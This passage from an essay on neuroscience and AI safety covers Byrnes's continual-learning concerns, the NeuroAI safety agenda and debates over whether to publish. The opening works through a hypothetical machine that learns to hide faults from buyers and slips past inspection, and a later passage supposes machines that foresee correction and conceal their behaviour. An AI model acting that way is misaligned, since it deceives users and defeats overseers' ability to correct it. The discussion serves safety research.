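After release, the machine accidentally omits a fault, and the buyer doesn't notice. It expected −5 points and got 3, an error of 8. If it changes its values by half of each error, as in the cake example, the value of hiding faults rises to −1. A second such mistake raises it to 1, and a third to 2. The machine now prefers hiding faults to honesty, although nobody has changed its reward function. Even if one buyer in ten caught it, hiding faults would earn an average of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2 points, so the preference would probably last. An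 inspection on the day of release would have missed this change, because the machine still valued honesty more then.

Byrnes compares this with raising children, who may behave as their parents wish until they move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. He suggests that designers of a long-lived machine "should mostly forget about the childhood environment" and ask what its reward function will teach it in the real world. This advice may underrate early training. A machine that already valued honesty and understood how it learned might avoid situations that would make it dishonest, much as people refuse addictive drugs. But a machine with bad values could protect them in the same way.

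Engineers now correct a reinforcement learner by watching what it does, switching it off, changing the reward or the training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this method to work for some time and then fail once a machine can foresee the correction and hide what it is doing. Continual learning makes correction harder because engineers could never safely stop watching.

One partial solution would be to keep a copy of the machine from the day it passed its tests and let the copy veto what the later version does. Byrnes thinks this is reasonable, but points out that the later version might trick the copy, or might have changed for the better and be held back by it. A company could also let its machine learn in batches, by updating a copy with a week's experience and testing it before putting it to work. This would keep some of the value of testing, but the machine couldn't use a new skill for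 days, and a rival company might not accept the delay.

### The NeuroAI safety agenda

Mineault and colleagues proposed a much broader programme for using neuroscience to make AI safer. They assessed whether each of eight approaches could help AI cope with unfamiliar inputs, help people specify what it should do, or help them verify that it was following the specification. Some approaches would simulate a brain, with or without its body. Others would train AI on brain recordings, or give it a series of tasks modelled on the challenges that animals faced as they evolved. The programme also includes designing networks to be transparent, for example by dividing them into modules and keeping their connections sparse.

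Their most developed proposal addresses a weakness of image-recognition networks. A change too small for people to notice can make a network label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. The researchers want to build "digital twins" of sensory systems by training networks to predict how an animal's neurons respond to what it sees or hears. Scientists could examine every connection in the twin, work out why animals are much harder to fool, and use the answer to make AI more robust.

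Another proposal is to infer the brain's reward function from its dopamine signals. The rule for temporal-difference learning can be rearranged to give the reward:

r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

When the person in the earlier example eats a second slice of cake, the error δ is 5, the slice already has a value of 5, and nothing follows it. The reward must therefore be 10, as the example assumed. Working out the reward this way is much harder in a real animal, because researchers have to estimate the values, and dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals that vary with the animal's state. If it worked, researchers could learn what the brain rewards without tracing every circuit in the hypothalamus.

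The researchers say that some of the most promising approaches are impossible today for lack of data and tools. The number of neurons scientists can record doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. The researchers also suspect that AI researchers have already adopted many of neuroscience's most useful ideas about interpretability.

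There has been some progress since 2024, mostly on digital twins. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a model of mouse visual cortex that could predict responses to kinds of image it had not been trained on. The *Proceedings of the First Workshop on NeuroAI Multimodal Intelligence @ AAAI 2026* (2026) include another study of how such twins handle unfamiliar images. These studies are useful, but they test whether a twin responds like a mouse's brain, not whether copying that brain makes an AI system safer.

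Some money is available for the agenda through Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, which takes applications all year. Foresight Institute also lists a project on whether brain-computer interfaces could help people oversee advanced AI in real time. But the roadmap calls for large investments in recording the brain, and the main American source of such money, the BRAIN Initiative, has shrunk. It was a $680 million programme by 2023, but its budget for 2025 was $321 million, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*.

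People interested in NeuroAI have not always been interested in safety. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, organises the field around three things AI does badly: acting in the physical world, learning without becoming brittle, and using data and energy efficiently. Better learning might make AI more reliable, but progress on any of the three would also make it more capable.

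### Whether to publish

Mineault and colleagues prefer research that improves safety without greatly increasing what AI can do. In neuroscience, safety gains and capability gains are hard to separate. A discovery about how the cortex learns could help engineers predict a machine's behaviour, but it could also help them build the machine before anyone can control it.

Bostrom raised a version of this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compared emulating a whole brain with designing an AI from principles its makers understand, and with building a hybrid that borrows from the brain without anyone fully understanding why it works. He called the hybrid "neuromorphic AI", though it need not run on neuromorphic chips, and considered it probably the most dangerous of the three. Research aimed at emulation might produce the hybrid first, because engineers could use half-understood findings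 about the cortex long before they could copy a whole brain. Even successful emulation might not end the danger, since people or their emulations could then build other kinds of AI.

Whether brain research lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether it produces emulation or a hybrid first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk is 20% with a designed AI, 30% with a hybrid and 10% with emulation. Brain research would then lower the risk if the chance of getting emulation before the hybrid were above 50%. But if emulation also led to a later AI with its own 10% risk, the total risk with emulation would be 19%, and that chance would have to be above about 91%.

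Bostrom's ranking is less persuasive than it was in 2014, because the main alternative to brain-like AI is now the LLM. Developers understand how they train LLMs but not much of what the models learn, so a brain-like machine might be no harder to understand. His worry about the order of discoveries still applies, since researchers have mapped a fly's brain but are nowhere near emulating a person's.

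Safety researchers also depend on open science. Byrnes built his theory of human motives largely from published studies of the hypothalamus and brainstem. ARC Prize could find out what accounted for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score because Sapient had released the code. If companies kept brain-inspired designs secret, outsiders would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the machines' goals.

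One compromise would be to publish work on drives and withhold any learning algorithm that worked very well. This would fit Byrnes's view that researchers should understand motives first. The compromise would be harder to apply to raw data. The MICrONS map of mouse cortex is useful to anyone who studies the brain, but its funders paid for it in the hope of finding rules for machine learning.

McCaleb says that George's programme will follow Astera's commitment to open science, because he thinks AGI research will go better if many groups can build on the programme's discoveries than if Astera keeps them secret. In his announcement, he mentions no exception for dangerous findings. The policy should let outsiders check Astera's claims about safety, but it could also speed up progress on AGI, which worries Byrnes. Because publication can't be undone, Astera would need to agree on any exceptions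 before George's team finds an algorithm that it might want to withhold.
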